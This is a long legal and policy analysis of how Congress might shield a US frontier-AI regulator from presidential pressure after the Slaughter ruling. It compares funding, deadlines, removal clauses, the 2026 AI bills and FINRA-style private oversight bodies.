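Most agencies rely on a yearly vote in Congress for their money, but Congress can instead give an agency a permanent source of funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) draws its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap set by law. Lenders argued that this violated the Constitution's rule that the government may spend public money only under appropriations made by law. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 7–2 in 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation need only be a law that identifies a source of public money and the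 purposes for which the government may spend it.

So permanent funding carries little legal risk, at least if the law sets a cap and a purpose, as the CFPB's does. But it protects a regulator from Congress much better than from the president. The CFPB's statute lets its director decide how much the bureau reasonably needs. In February 2025, Trump's acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would take nothing for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the cap almost in half. In November, the Justice Department argued that the bureau could not lawfully draw any more money while the Federal Reserve was running losses. A federal judge rejected that reading in December.

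An AI law could prevent the first of these moves by fixing the amount of funding and requiring the Treasury to transfer it automatically. It could also, like the CFPB's law, exempt the money from apportionment, the process by which the White House budget office releases funds in stages. Even then, a president could appoint commissioners who left the money unspent.

### Duties, deadlines and automatic rules

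Congress can give a regulator less room to yield to pressure by setting specific duties and deadlines in the law. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts order an agency to take action it has unlawfully withheld. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited this to specific actions that the law requires. A judge could therefore order the example commission to publish a threshold decision by a legal deadline of 1 March, but not to "monitor AI risks effectively".

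Somebody must also have the right to sue, and a danger that AI poses to everyone rarely gives any one person that right. A duty to publish information may be easier to enforce. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue because they were denied information that an election law entitled them to see. Congress could likewise give the public a right to the commission's test summaries and threshold reviews. The Court has since become stricter about such claims, so plaintiffs would need to show what the missing information prevented them from doing.

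Agencies often miss deadlines, and a court order forcing them to act may take years. Congress can avoid that problem by writing a rule that takes effect automatically if the agency doesn't act. A 1984 law made land disposal of untreated hazardous waste illegal on a series of dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set treatment standards by then. Companies that needed somewhere to put their waste therefore wanted the agency to finish the standards. The EPA issued the last big set in May 1990, the month of the final deadline.

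The law could itself require a license above a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, starting on a fixed date, and set basic safety conditions that apply until the commission writes better ones. The requirement would take effect even if a president left commission seats empty or told commissioners to delay. This is probably the best available protection against deliberate inaction, and it carries little legal risk because Congress makes the rule. However, a threshold chosen in 2027 could be badly out of date by 2029. A president could also decline to enforce the requirement, so it would work best if developers' customers, insurers or investors had their own reasons to demand a license.

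### Published reasons, published votes and White House review

Federal law already requires multimember agencies to record each member's final vote and to hold many of their meetings in public. These rules mostly don't apply when Congress gives the same job to a single official. Publishing votes lets the Senate, journalists and later employers see which commissioners gave in to pressure, though it doesn't stop them from giving in.

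Requiring the commission to publish its reasons gives more protection, because a court judges an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the commerce secretary's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that he had contrived it. A commission that refused a license because the president disliked a developer's chief executive would have to invent another reason and find evidence for it. The protection is weaker when the commission favors a company, since that company won't sue.

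Presidents can also shape a rule before an agency publishes it. Executive Order 14215, which Trump signed in February 2025, requires independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House office that reviews regulations. That office had long reviewed executive departments' rules but not those of most independent commissions. The order also tells the budget director to set performance standards for the heads of independent agencies and to check whether the agencies' spending fits the president's policies. It bars federal employees from advancing an official view of the law that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its regulation of banks.

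If an AI commission's rules were subject to White House review, a proposal to cut the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would go there first. Reviewers can catch bad rules and compare the work of different agencies, which could be useful when a compute rule affects electricity supply and exports. But a developer that had failed to persuade the commissioners would get a second chance with the president's staff.

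After *Slaughter*, Congress would achieve little by exempting the commission's rules from White House approval. The president could dismiss commissioners who published a rule without that approval, and he could quote Roberts's phrase "general administrative control" to argue that the exemption was unconstitutional.

Requiring disclosure would be safer. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must put the drafts it sends to the White House budget office in a public file, together with other agencies' written comments and its own replies. A similar duty in an AI law would show whether a threshold changed during the review. The file would be incomplete, because White House staff could telephone instead of writing, and a president might claim executive privilege over his own conversations.

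Publication requirements matter only if someone keeps producing work to publish. The Commerce Department has a small center that tests new AI models, known in the bills as CAISI and more recently as CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A law could require the center to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days, with exceptions for dangerous details and trade secrets.

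### Findings by career staff

Congress could assign technical findings to career engineers and leave the political decisions to the commissioners. The engineers might find, for example, that a training run used 3 × 10^26 operations or that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon. The commissioners would then decide how to respond. If they rejected a finding, they would have to explain why in public.

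An AI law would have to let the commissioners overrule their engineers' findings, but it could make them do so openly. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that administrative patent judges could not make final decisions for the executive branch, because the president had not appointed them with the Senate's consent. The Court therefore let the head of the patent office review their decisions.

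The Clean Air Act similarly requires the EPA to explain any differences between a proposed air quality standard and its scientific advisers' recommendations. The agency's leaders have gotten around this by replacing the advisers. The Biden administration dismissed the whole panel in 2021, and the Trump administration did the same in 2025.

Career employees have been harder to replace than outside advisers, because most can be dismissed only for poor performance or misconduct and can appeal to an outside board. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, issued a rule that weakens this protection. It lets the president move career posts that influence policy into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. People in those posts keep their jobs but lose the right to appeal to the board and the usual procedures before a dismissal. The office expected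 the rule to affect about 50,000 positions, or 2% of the workforce.

The administration argues that elected leaders can't carry out their program if officials who shape policy can obstruct it and keep their jobs. An engineer who only measures compute shouldn't count as such an official. But the more the engineer's findings matter to a license decision, the easier it is to argue that the engineer influences policy. Congress could prevent the reclassification by stating in the law that the technical staff belong to the ordinary civil service. It can do this because the new category depends on powers that Congress gave the president and can limit.

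*Slaughter* leaves open whether the president could then dismiss the engineers anyway. Roberts wrote that "Subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him", which could cover almost anyone in an agency. But he also wrote that the Court was not ruling on officials who were not before it. In his concurrence, Gorsuch described the ruling as one about "principal officers", the senior officials whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent.

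Other evidence favors the narrower reading. In 1886, in *United States v. Perkins*, the Supreme Court held that Congress may restrict the dismissal of lower officers when it lets a department head appoint them. In *Slaughter*, Roberts quoted the nineteenth-century justice Joseph Story, who thought the First Congress had decided that legislation could not restrict removal, "at least" for officers whose appointment Congress could not assign to somebody else. That leaves room for Congress to limit the removal of everyone lower down. Job protections for engineers who measure and report would therefore probably survive *Slaughter*, though they would not help if a president closed the engineers' office. Protections for a chief engineer with power to halt a training run would be much more likely to be struck down.

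A modest form of removal protection might still survive. Congress could create a chief evaluator with narrow duties, whom the commission would choose and could remove only for cause. The president could dismiss the commissioners at will, and they could overrule any of the evaluator's findings. The evaluator might fit the exception for inferior officers that the Court has kept since *Morrison*. But a president who wanted to remove the evaluator could replace the commissioners with people willing to find a cause.

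### Review in court

Congress can decide how much access to the courts a company gets. Companies get very little under export controls, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and court review. That exemption helps explain how the Commerce Department could settle the Fable 5 dispute informally. If an AI law used the same legal basis, its regulator would have the same freedom.

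A separate licensing law could require public comment on rules, a written decision on each application and an appeal directly to a federal appeals court within a short time. These provisions would mainly protect companies from arbitrary refusals. Congress could also set a deadline for each decision and let the applicant ask a court to enforce it, which would limit how long a president could use a pending application as leverage. The legal risk is very small, but well-funded developers could use the same appeals to delay unwelcome rules.

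### What happens if Congress includes removal protection anyway

Some lawmakers may want to put a removal clause in an AI law, perhaps hoping that a later Court will overrule *Slaughter*. Under the doctrine of severability, judges would probably strike out only that clause, as they have with earlier agencies. Courts ask whether Congress would have preferred the law without the invalid part or no law at all, and in removal cases they have usually assumed that Congress would have kept the rest.

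Roberts wrote in a footnote that Congress's reliance on independence, which Sotomayor had stressed, mattered only to severability, if at all. He pointed out that in *Seila Law*, Sotomayor herself had supported striking a clause and keeping the agency, and said that she was free to argue for a different approach "in a case in which the severability question is before us". The Court therefore left open the possibility that a court could strike down an agency along with its independence, but it did not encourage that result.

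In a new law, Congress can state whether the rest should survive if a court strikes down one part, and courts normally follow such instructions. Congress can also provide a replacement for that part. The 1985 deficit law at issue in *Bowsher v. Synar* included one. Congress suspected that the comptroller general's role might be unconstitutional, so it added a fallback procedure under which it would vote on the spending cuts itself. The Supreme Court let the fallback take effect.

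### A fallback clause for the example commission

Suppose Congress gives the example commission a removal clause and provides that three of the commission's powers will end 180 days after a court finally holds the clause invalid: changing thresholds, licensing training runs, and fining companies or halting training after in-house hearings. The commission would keep its chip registry, inspections, lawsuits and reports to Congress.

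The argument for this fallback is that licensing is valuable when used carefully but dangerous when a president uses it to reward friends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that licensing does 10 units of good a year if the president leaves the commission alone and 15 units of harm if he misuses it. Ending the power does neither. Congress should then prefer the fallback if it thinks the chance of misuse is above 40%, the point at which the expected benefit (0.6 × 10) equals the expected harm (0.4 × 15).

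The clause would also address Gorsuch's worry that a president's veto keeps Congress from taking powers back. The powers would expire unless Congress passed a new law, so a president who wanted to keep them would have to bargain with Congress.

But after *Slaughter* a court would almost certainly strike down the removal clause, so the commission's powers would last only until someone brought the right case. The obvious plaintiff would be a developer that had been refused a license, and its victory would end licensing for the whole industry. A president who opposed regulation could also dismiss a commissioner and decline to defend the clause in court, so that the ruling ended powers he could not persuade Congress to repeal.

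States might benefit too, since their AI rules are easier to defend while no federal license exists. People who wanted federal licensing under any president would lose, because they would have accepted a law that looked strong when it passed but a few years later probably contained little more than a registry and inspections.

A better version would provide substitutes for the commission's powers if a court struck down the removal clause. The threshold could stay at the number written in the law, which would still apply directly to developers. The commission could lose its in-house hearings but keep the right to ask a federal judge to halt a training run. Developers would gain much less from challenging the clause, and a president could not stop a company's work without convincing a court. But a president could still decline to seek an order, so the arrangement would do less to prevent weak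 enforcement than to prevent abuse of companies.

Congress could also have the commission's powers lapse when the president dismisses a member without cause, instead of when a court rules on the clause. The commission would then keep its powers under a president who made no such dismissals. But this trigger would directly penalize a dismissal that the Constitution allows, which makes it easier to challenge than one that follows a court's judgment. No court has ruled on either kind of trigger for an agency like this.

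If Congress left out the removal clause, the law would not need a fallback in case a court struck that clause down. Congress could enact the safer version from the start, with a fixed threshold, duties that apply automatically and a requirement that a judge approve any order to halt training.

### The bills of late 2026

The FRONTIER Act moved fastest. It began as the provisions on frontier models in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced those provisions as a separate bill on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after the draft appeared. Trahan issued a revised version in November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

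The July text of the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put an under secretary for AI security in charge. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, which the 2024 Senate bill would have required for its under secretary. The official would license private organizations to check the largest developers' safety measures. These verifiers would have to show independence from the AI industry and follow rules on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure. Under the bill's definition, adequate safety depends on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Reasonable people could disagree greatly about that comparison, and the official overseeing it could be dismissed at will.

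The July text limits the under secretary in other ways. The under secretary must issue the main rules within 180 days, after public comment, and must review the compute and spending thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision with reasons. Any change to the thresholds can't take effect for 180 days, which gives Congress and the courts time to react. State attorneys general may opt in to receive some of the reports and referrals that companies and verifiers send to the government. This is a useful safeguard because the president can't dismiss state attorneys general.

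The under secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. If tests showed that models trained with a tenth of the original compute had become dangerous, only Congress could bring them under the law. A president could therefore use the thresholds to reduce regulation, subject to the bill's criteria, but not to expand it. Supporters may see the ban on lowering thresholds as protection for smaller companies.

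The bill's wording shows why its definitions would still cause disputes in court. The bill counts compute used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which settles one likely dispute, but it does not mention compute that older models use to generate training data. It also prints the threshold as "10✖26" operations, which taken literally is 260. A judge would surely read that as 10^26, but some of the harder gaps will have no obvious answer.

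The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act draft, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a dangerous model. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

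Anthropic took a different approach in a draft bill that it circulated to lawmakers and Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web reported that month, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that under the draft the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today.

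The table compares the four proposals. For the FRONTIER Act, it uses the July text except in the row on state laws, which reflects the November revision. A dash means that the published accounts of a proposal leave the point open.

| Device | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | None specified for the under secretary | — | None for the commerce secretary, who can block releases | — |
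| Party balance and quorum | None, because one official is in charge | — | None for the secretary's decisions | — |
| Funding outside yearly appropriations | — | — | — | — |
| Duties and deadlines | Main rules within 180 days, threshold reviews every two years | Approval before release | Emergency halts almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | — |
| Published reasons | Required for threshold reviews | — | — | — |
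| Technical findings | Licensed private verifiers, with expert panels advising on their licenses | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside companies | Outside evaluators, who need no license |
| Court review | Available for rules made after public comment | — | — | A court must agree before the government blocks a model |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force | Some would be overridden, though Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording |

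Funding is the least developed part of these plans. The Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. An authorization only permits Congress to provide money later, so CAISI would still depend on a yearly vote.

The proposals also protect against different kinds of pressure. Anthropic's draft would do the most to stop a president from blocking a model for political reasons, because he would need evidence that convinced a judge. But it would do little about a president who never went to court to block one, and the high standard of proof would help a developer that wanted to release a risky model. The SAFE AI Act draft would do the most to reduce the government's dependence on companies for information, because government evaluators would test the models. It would also give the president's appointees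 the most power over what developers may build.

Choosing between them partly requires guessing who will be president. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay the SAFE draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. If Congress passed the draft in July 2027, most of its measures would take effect in January 2029, the month the next president takes office.

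## Could a private body under government supervision be independent instead?

The three leading AI bills would all leave decisions about frontier models to officials whom the president can dismiss. He cannot dismiss the directors of a private organization. Several people have therefore proposed a self-regulatory body for AI, a private organization that would write and enforce binding rules for developers under a government agency's supervision. But courts accept such bodies only when the agency can overrule them, and since *Slaughter* the president can dismiss whoever runs the agency.

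### How FINRA works

Most of these plans copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit corporation that regulates US securities brokers. Brokers must belong to it to trade securities for customers. Thomas, the main advocate of a FINRA for AI, says FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as much as the SEC's. Industry fees fund it. Its board has twelve public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with a member firm, and ten industry governors.

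FINRA writes rules on matters such as how brokers treat customers, supervise employees and keep records. Major changes need public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA's staff examine firms and investigate suspected violations, and FINRA can fine, suspend or permanently bar a broker. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The SEC can also remove a FINRA governor after a hearing, but only for serious failings such as willfully breaking the securities laws.

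The SEC started with much less control. In 1934 Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, and it soon extended the approach to other brokers. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. In 1975, after self-regulation had left gaps, Congress gave the SEC much more power to change the private bodies' rules, review their disciplinary decisions and enforce the law directly. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicts that an AI version would also come under closer federal control, because a private body that can keep a company out of its market will always attract demands for it.

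FINRA's critics think it is too lenient with its members. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, considers its fines too low, and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA can label high-risk firms "restricted" to warn investors. It labeled none in the first year it had this power, although an economic consulting firm thought at least 13 should qualify.

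Thomas replies that supervision has repaired some failures. In a 1994 scandal, dealers had kept their profit margins wide by avoiding price quotes in odd eighths of a dollar, and the SEC responded by requiring more varied boards with seats for the public. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, so outsiders could watch each one closely, but each would have far more political influence than an ordinary broker. Steele (2026) draws a more cautious lesson from financial history in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, which is that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but should not replace public oversight.

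### The proposals of 2026

Thomas published his first version in April 2026. In June, Google released a framework for federal AI governance that adopted the FINRA structure and called the new body a "FARO". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, followed with a personal essay on 14 July.

Hassabis proposed a standards body that the leading AI companies would pay for and the federal government would oversee. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from open-source AI. The body would decide which models count as frontier models and test them, working with government laboratories where national security was at stake. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the government could make them compulsory for any model distributed in the United States.

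The essay won unusual support from Hassabis's competitors. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who has generally opposed anything like a licensing regime, preferred its proposal to direct government regulation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary participation but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, along with independent audits.

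Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would answer to the SEC. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it, according to the report, which Claims Journal republished. The plan was meant to give developers more certainty after the improvised restrictions on Fable 5 and other models. Bloomberg could not establish what tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it, or how the SEC would supervise companies that did not sell shares to the public.

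### What became of the Bessent plan

The plan got as far as a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization for frontier developers, according to two people who had seen a draft and are cited in The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 28 August, Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, already described the effort as stalled.

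An executive order could not have created a full equivalent of FINRA, because only Congress can require every developer to join a private body and make that body's rules binding. Trump's earlier order on advanced models also stated that nothing in the relevant section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet.

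By September, Bessent was stressing AI companies' own responsibility and warning that the government would not shield them from liability (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). On 29 September the president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) describes the accord as making industry self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of safety failures.

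The accord asks each company for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports. The accord imposes no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short, but it was unclear how anyone would enforce the pact (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*).

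Auditors soon complained that their work lacked rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that firms doing careful audits need protection from being undercut by firms that don't. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Both writers work for firms that sell audits and would gain from such rules, but their concern is reasonable because a company that can choose its auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one.

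The accord says it may eventually make sense to write its steps into law. By early December 2026, the White House had not announced a FINRA-style body for AI.

### A board that only its own members can remove

Thomas's second article, from July, contains the most detailed design so far. He accepts that the president will control any supervising agency, so he relies on the private body's board for independence. Its governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. They would be better protected than FINRA's governors, whom the SEC can remove for serious failings.

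Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Member companies would elect the industry governors, so no company would automatically get a seat. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates to the board, and each candidate would need separate majorities of the industry and independent governors. The supervisor could veto the board's choice.

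This process weakens the board's independence in two ways. The industry could block any independent governor who seemed too strict, and the veto would give the president an indirect way to empty seats on the board. Suppose the board has five industry governors and seven independent ones, all with staggered five-year terms. Five or six of the seven independent terms would end during a four-year presidency, so a supervisor who vetoed every replacement could leave the industry with a majority. Congress could prevent this by letting governors stay until their successors take office, or by requiring the supervisor to give reasons for each veto that a court could review.

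The supervisor would approve the private body's budget, and a levy on compute providers would fund it. Congress would set upper and lower limits on the levy as a share of compute spending. Providers would pass the cost on to their customers. Thomas prefers this to fees on developers because it spreads the cost and gives no single developer much leverage. He assumes that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, so 200 would cost $200 million, or 0.1% of a hypothetical $200 billion in compute spending. But the levy would not separate the body from its members as cleanly as Thomas suggests, because companies like Google both own a lot of compute and train frontier models.

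In April, Thomas wanted Congress to create a new agency as supervisor. By July he preferred to build one inside the Commerce Department from part of CAISI, the government's AI testing center, because the SEC lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge cyber or biological threats. He gives the supervisor considerable power:

- It would approve every rule before the rule took effect. It could also demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the private body failed to respond adequately.
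- It would decide which developers must join, starting with those that have a model trained on at least 10^26 operations. The private body could only advise, because its members would benefit from choosing who else gets a vote.
- It could enforce the rules directly against developers, and it could penalize the private body for failing to enforce them.

This makes the supervisor's own position important. PBS News described informal reporting to the White House, which suggests that CAISI would start from a weak position.

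Thomas wants limits on how far the supervisor may edit the body's rules, with public comment, written reasons and court review. He admits that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including high salaries and industry funding. He argues for a private body because Congress has repeatedly given such advantages to self-regulatory bodies but has never given all of them to a government regulator.

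### How a dispute over a failed test would reach a court

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and the private body's tests find that it gives useful help with a biological weapon. The developer says the testers merely got it to repeat published information. Under Thomas's design, the dispute could pass through six stages:

1. The body's examination staff tell the developer that the model has failed and cannot be deployed, even for use inside the company.
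2. The developer contests the finding, and the two sides try to settle. The developer might add safeguards and take the test again.
3. If they can't agree, the body holds a formal hearing and issues a decision.
4. The developer appeals to the board, where independent governors hold the majority.
5. The developer appeals to the supervisor.
6. The developer appeals to a federal court.

The president's best opportunity comes at the fifth stage. He could not dismiss the examiners or the governors, but he could tell the supervisor to clear the model, and he could dismiss an official who refused. The private body probably could not challenge that decision in court. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that FINRA's predecessor could not appeal when the SEC overturned its disciplinary decision, because it was like a lower tribunal reversed by a higher one. Unless Congress gave someone else the right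 to sue, the supervisor's approval would be final.

The design protects developers from a hostile president much better than it protects the public from a lenient one. If the president wanted the supervisor to block a model because he disliked the developer, the company could appeal to a court and cite any finding in its favor from the earlier stages.

The president could also act outside this process. The supervisor could raise the membership threshold to 10^27 operations, which would exempt the developer from all the rules, or bring its own case against a model that the private body had passed. The Commerce Department could still use its export controls, as it did against Fable 5.

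Even so, the private stages would change how a president gets the decision he wants. A private board could refuse him, as the nuclear commissioners refused President Carter over the Tarapur fuel, and the supervisor would then have to overrule the board openly. This design probably can't provide more independence than that.

Six stages could also take longer than a model stays useful. The Cato commentary suggests that Congress set deadlines for the agency's review and decide in advance whether a company may deploy a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal. The rule on deployment during appeals would matter a great deal for a dangerous model, because months of use under inadequate safeguards could do harm that a later ruling could not undo.

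### Freedman's accredited testers

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, would give private bodies less power. In his Transformer commentary, he separates measuring what a model can do from deciding how much danger is acceptable. Private testers, which he calls independent verification organizations, would do most of the measuring. Elected officials and government agencies would set the standards, impose fines and stop releases.

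As the system's central body, CAISI would develop measurement methods, run its own tests and receive the private testers' reports. The testers would compete, and Freedman expects those that find risks accurately and propose affordable fixes to win more work. A tester that lost its independence would lose its accreditation. The system would produce a shared public account of what models can do, which Congress, states and federal agencies could use.

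Competition improves testing only if whoever chooses the tester wants an accurate answer. If developers choose, a tester can win business by being lenient. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding of AI evaluators to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, which were paid by the companies whose securities they rated. They suggest tying funding to access, so that a developer would commit for several years both to paying for the tests and to opening its models, including unreleased ones. The developer then couldn't quietly withdraw either one after a bad result. A government office could also assign testers to models at random.

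Accreditation creates a second weakness. If a federal official decides which testers may work, the president can dismiss that official and appoint someone who withdraws accreditation from an inconvenient tester. Accreditation by several states would make this harder. Freedman reports that Connecticut and Virginia have passed bills establishing independent verification for AI. California lawmakers were considering a related bill, SB 813, in April 2026. It would let a state commission license verifiers, who could give AI companies some protection from liability. Thomas objects that a voluntary scheme of this kind would not stop companies from competing to spend less on safety.

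An anonymous commenter on Freedman's article raises a harder problem, that an administration may ignore findings it dislikes. The commenter cites the Fable 5 episode, in which the Commerce Department overrode the developer's view that the weaknesses were minor and already known. An administration that did this might not wait for a private tester's assessment either. The commenter adds that financial auditors can be independent because law and liability support them, whereas Freedman relies mainly on testers' reputations.

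Freedman answers that no administration could make the facts disappear, because states and Congress could act on the same findings. This check works better when a president wants to ignore a danger than when he exaggerates one, since a state can restrict a model that the federal government allows but cannot lift a federal export control. It also depends on publication, but some findings would be too dangerous to publish, and the government might classify others. Nguyen and colleagues want rules from the beginning on which results are public, which go only to the developer, and which are classified, because officials tend to expand secrecy when its limits are undefined.

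Congress could make findings harder to ignore by requiring the agency to answer each serious finding in writing within 30 days, or by having a failed test block a model's release until an official publicly overrides it. The second rule would give the test legal force, so courts would look much more closely at who ran it.

### What the Constitution lets a private body do

The private nondelegation doctrine limits how much government power Congress can give to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set working hours for the whole industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a law that let private boards propose coal prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. Since then, courts have mainly asked whether the private body is subordinate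 to an agency that makes the final decision.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Consumers' Research* helps AI proposals in two ways. The Court accepted the private company's role in the subsidy fund because the FCC remained in charge. It also required no numerical cap on the fund's charges, so a compute levy should be fairly safe if the supervisor approves it and it stays within limits set by Congress.

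Recent litigation over horseracing shows how much control the supervisor needs. In 2020 Congress authorized a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under the FTC's supervision. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the Authority's rulemaking power because the FTC could check only whether the rules were consistent with the statute. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC change the rules itself.

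Courts then disagreed about enforcement. The Sixth Circuit upheld the revised law in 2023, and the Eighth Circuit refused to block it in 2024. The Fifth Circuit accepted the new rulemaking arrangement but held that the authority had too much freedom to investigate and punish people on its own. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three rulings and told the courts to reconsider them in light of *Consumers' Research*. Thomas tries to avoid the Fifth Circuit's objection by letting the government supervisor in his proposal bring its own cases and punish the private body for neglecting its work.

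The most relevant case for a blocked AI model is *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*. FINRA accused Alpine, a brokerage firm, of violating an earlier disciplinary order and began a fast-track process to expel it. Expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed the merits, and Alpine would probably have gone out of business before that review. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had passed. The ruling was preliminary, and the court let FINRA continue its case.

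An AI body that took a model off the market before any government review would face the same objection. Thomas leaves suspensions of deployed models to the supervisor, which avoids this objection. It is less clear whether the objection applies when a model fails a test before release. The statute would forbid deployment until the model passed, so the developer would lose money every week before any public official had decided anything. A short deadline for the supervisor's review would reduce the risk. The statute could also follow electricity law, under which a penalty from the private body that enforces grid standards cannot take effect until at least 31 days after the body notifies the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which can review the penalty.

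Each of these solutions gives more power to someone the president can dismiss. As the Cato commentary argues, loose supervision leaves a private body with public power and too little accountability, while tight supervision brings back the delays and political control that the body was supposed to avoid.

### When does a private board become part of the government?

Congress can't avoid *Slaughter* just by calling a regulator private. The audit board in *Free Enterprise Fund* was a nonprofit corporation, and the law that created it said its members were not government employees. But both sides agreed that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes, and the Supreme Court proceeded on that basis. The Court cited its 1995 ruling on Amtrak, the passenger railroad. Under that ruling, a corporation is governmental if Congress creates it by a special law to pursue public goals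 and the government has permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. The SEC appointed every member of the audit board.

The Court contrasted that board with private self-regulatory bodies in the securities industry, calling it a "Government-created, Government-appointed entity". Thomas's design is mostly private by that standard, since the supervisor can veto governors but does not choose them. The riskiest part is choosing the first independent governors. Thomas suggests that the statute could name them, or a committee including the supervisor and political representatives could select them. A single round of government appointments is probably safer than a permanent power to appoint, but it could still be challenged.

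Congress would therefore do better to recognize an existing organization than to create one. In April, Thomas proposed using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that already coordinates risk management among most leading developers. The forum would still need a new board with an independent majority.

If a court found that the body was governmental, the rule that only the board may remove its governors would almost certainly fail. The governors would hold executive power, so the president would have to be able to remove them, or at least to control someone who could. Naming governors in the statute would also be a problem, because Congress may not appoint federal officers itself.

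### The argument that FINRA is unconstitutional

The Washington Legal Foundation, which generally favors free markets and limited government, thinks a regulator's private status makes matters worse. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) summarizes the brief the foundation filed in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. The foundation argues that FINRA enforces federal law, so the people who run it must be appointed in a way the Appointments Clause allows. The president must nominate senior officers and the Senate must confirm them, but Congress may let the president alone, a court or a department head appoint junior ones. Nobody appoints FINRA's governors, examiners or hearing officers in any of these ways. Morgan concludes that there can't be a FINRA for AI because presidential power can't be given to a private body.

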